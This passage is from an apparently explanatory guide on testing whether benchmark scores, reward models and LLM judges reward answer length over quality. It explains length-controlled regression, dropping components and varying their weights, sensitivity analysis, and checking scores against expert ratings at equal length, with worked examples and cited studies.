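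Ghazaryan and Dönmez applied this method to a test in which five reward models picked the more pleasant of two situations. Every model favored longer descriptions, with β₁ between 0.07 and 0.14 per token, but accuracy at equal length stayed within 0.03 of raw accuracy for all five. The right descriptions averaged 14.4 words and the wrong ones 14.7, so the preference for length led to the right answer about as often as the wrong one.

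Length can matter much more than that average shows. For the Eurus model, accuracy at equal length was 0.524 and β₁ was 0.136. According to the regression, it would pick the right description 68% of the time when that description was five tokens longer, but only 36% of the time when it was five tokens shorter. On a test whose right answers tended to be longer, the model would look much more accurate. The five models were also close to guessing, with raw accuracies from 0.417 to 0.585. Rewording the question raised these to between 0.693 and 0.787, which changed accuracy far more than controlling for length did.

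Matching lengths can confirm the result of a regression. In another test, Ghazaryan and Dönmez had reward models choose between a stereotyped sentence that fitted the context and an unrelated sentence, which was usually shorter. They then replaced the unrelated sentences with others of almost exactly the same length as the fitting ones. The Skywork model chose the fitting sentence in 87% of pairs before the change and 90% after. The other four models also kept their original preference, so length didn't explain the results.

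A designer may also want to know which other features still influence verdicts once length is accounted for. In March 2026, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, measured this as a length-controlled change in win rate. Their data came from 27,734 pairs of answers that people and three judge models had compared. For each feature, such as being more concrete, they fit

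P(first answer wins) = σ(α + βD + γx)

where σ is the logistic function, D is 1 if the first answer has more of the feature and 0 if the second does, and x is the standardised difference in word count. They then switch D from 0 to 1 for every pair, leave x as it was, and average the change in probability. Repeating the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the pairs gives a 90% confidence interval.

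This differs from an intercept because the answers keep their actual lengths. Suppose α is −0.2, β is 0.4 and γ is 1. The feature adds 10 percentage points to the first answer's chance of winning when that answer's length advantage is average, but only 4 when the advantage is two standard deviations above average, because the longer answer would usually win anyway.

Controlling for length didn't make the judges agree with people. All three judges preferred answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes, whereas people preferred answers that allowed for flexibility and uncertainty.

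This step's main weakness is that the lengths of existing outputs may vary for reasons connected with quality. Running the same models at several verbosity settings helps, as in OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also does this, then adjusts each answer's score to a common reference length. An answer with a safety-critical error stays at zero, so it can't gain points for being short.

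### 5. Drop components and vary the weights

The designer removes one component at a time, recalculates the scores and records how many places each system moves. If removing a component with a small weight rearranges the ranking, that component had more influence than its weight suggested. If the ranking stays the same without the main quality component, the score barely measures quality.

Length can still influence a score even if removing the length term barely changes the ranking. In the invented benchmark where longer answers get higher marks for accuracy and style, removing the length term leaves about 93% of pairs in the same order because length still affects the score through those two components.

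Varying the weights can show how close a ranking is to changing. Answer P from the earlier comparison of formulas scored 0.9 for correctness, 0.8 for clarity and 0.3 for word count, while Q scored 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. Let length have a weight of v and let the other two components share the rest equally. The scores are then

P: 0.85(1 − v) + 0.3v

Q: 0.55(1 − v) + v

P leads whenever the weight v is below 0.30. Equal weights set v at 0.33, so lowering v by about 0.03 would be enough to put P ahead of Q.

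The formula also affects which answer leads. With a weighted geometric mean, P leads only when v is below 0.27. With the word count capped at 0.3, both answers get full marks for length, so P leads at any v below 1. A designer who varied the weight and the formula separately could miss combinations that change the order. For example, at v = 0.28, switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean moves Q ahead of P.

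For this reason, Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis Techniques as Tools for the Quality Assessment of Composite Indicators*, vary all the doubtful choices together, including the weights, the formula and the treatment of missing values. The method can also drop components. The result is a range of ranks for each country or system instead of a single rank. Paruolo and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2005 paper, describe this as a stress test of an index. They describe their own measure of effective importance as a test of the index's internal coherence.

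Suppose that all values of v from 0.1 to 0.5 are equally likely for P and Q, and that the three formulas are also equally likely. P comes first in 50% of cases with the arithmetic mean, 42% with the geometric mean and 100% with the cap, or 64% overall. Capping the count therefore matters more here than the choice between the two means.

These percentages depend on the range of weights. If the designer had considered only values of v from 0.1 to 0.2, P would always have come first. A ranking can also stay the same under every combination of weights and still be wrong. If the judge gives longer answers higher marks on every criterion, testing different positive weights won't reveal this bias.

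### 6. Check the score against experts at equal length

To establish that the score measures quality, the designer needs people who know the subject, because none of the steps so far can do this. One approach is to choose pairs of answers to the same task that differ clearly in score but by no more than about 10% in length. Experts who haven't seen the scores then pick the better answer in each pair.

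The designer calculates how often experts pick the higher-scoring output in pairs matched for length, and does the same for pairs of unequal length. If the experts agree with the score on 75% of the unequal pairs but only 52% of the matched ones, the score measures little except length, and the agreement on unequal pairs probably reflects the experts' own preference for longer answers.

The test needs more than a few dozen pairs. Ansari and colleagues calculated that they needed about 114 comparisons to have a 90% probability of distinguishing a true rate of 65% from the 50% expected by chance.

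If the experts rate single answers instead of pairs, the designer can use a partial correlation, which estimates how closely score and rating would agree among answers of the same length:

(r_se − r_sl × r_el)/√((1 − r_sl²)(1 − r_el²))

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared human ratings of 300 answers with those of two small judge models. Controlling for length changed the correlation with human ratings from 0.275 to 0.265 for LLaMA-3-8B and from 0.340 to 0.364 for Qwen2.5-7B. Length therefore did not explain the judges' poor agreement with people. However, the answers were very short, with a median of 77 characters, so length had little chance to matter.

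The formula gives no result for the ranks of the six invented systems. Score and tokens have a rank correlation of 1, so the denominator is zero and no part of the ranking is independent of length. With the original values, controlling for tokens raises the correlation between score and expert rating from −0.03 to 0.88. A designer could use the same six systems to argue that the score is worthless or that it is excellent once corrected. The remedy is to have experts rate many individual answers.

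Those answers should cover the full range of lengths. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) split the outputs in each of six datasets into four equal groups by length and measured how accurately four judge models assessed each group. Accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer in three datasets, but the six had no common pattern. An expert check that used only short or medium answers could therefore miss the outputs on which the judge is least reliable.

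The choice of raters also matters. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 agreed with people about 70% of the time on general requests but only about 30% of the time on academic and legal advice from Reddit, where random guessing would agree 50% of the time. On the academic questions, GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal replies, while Reddit users favoured concise, informal ones. A designer whose readers resemble those users would rank the replies better by reversing GPT-5.1's verdicts, although Reddit votes aren't expert ratings and a popular reply can be wrong.
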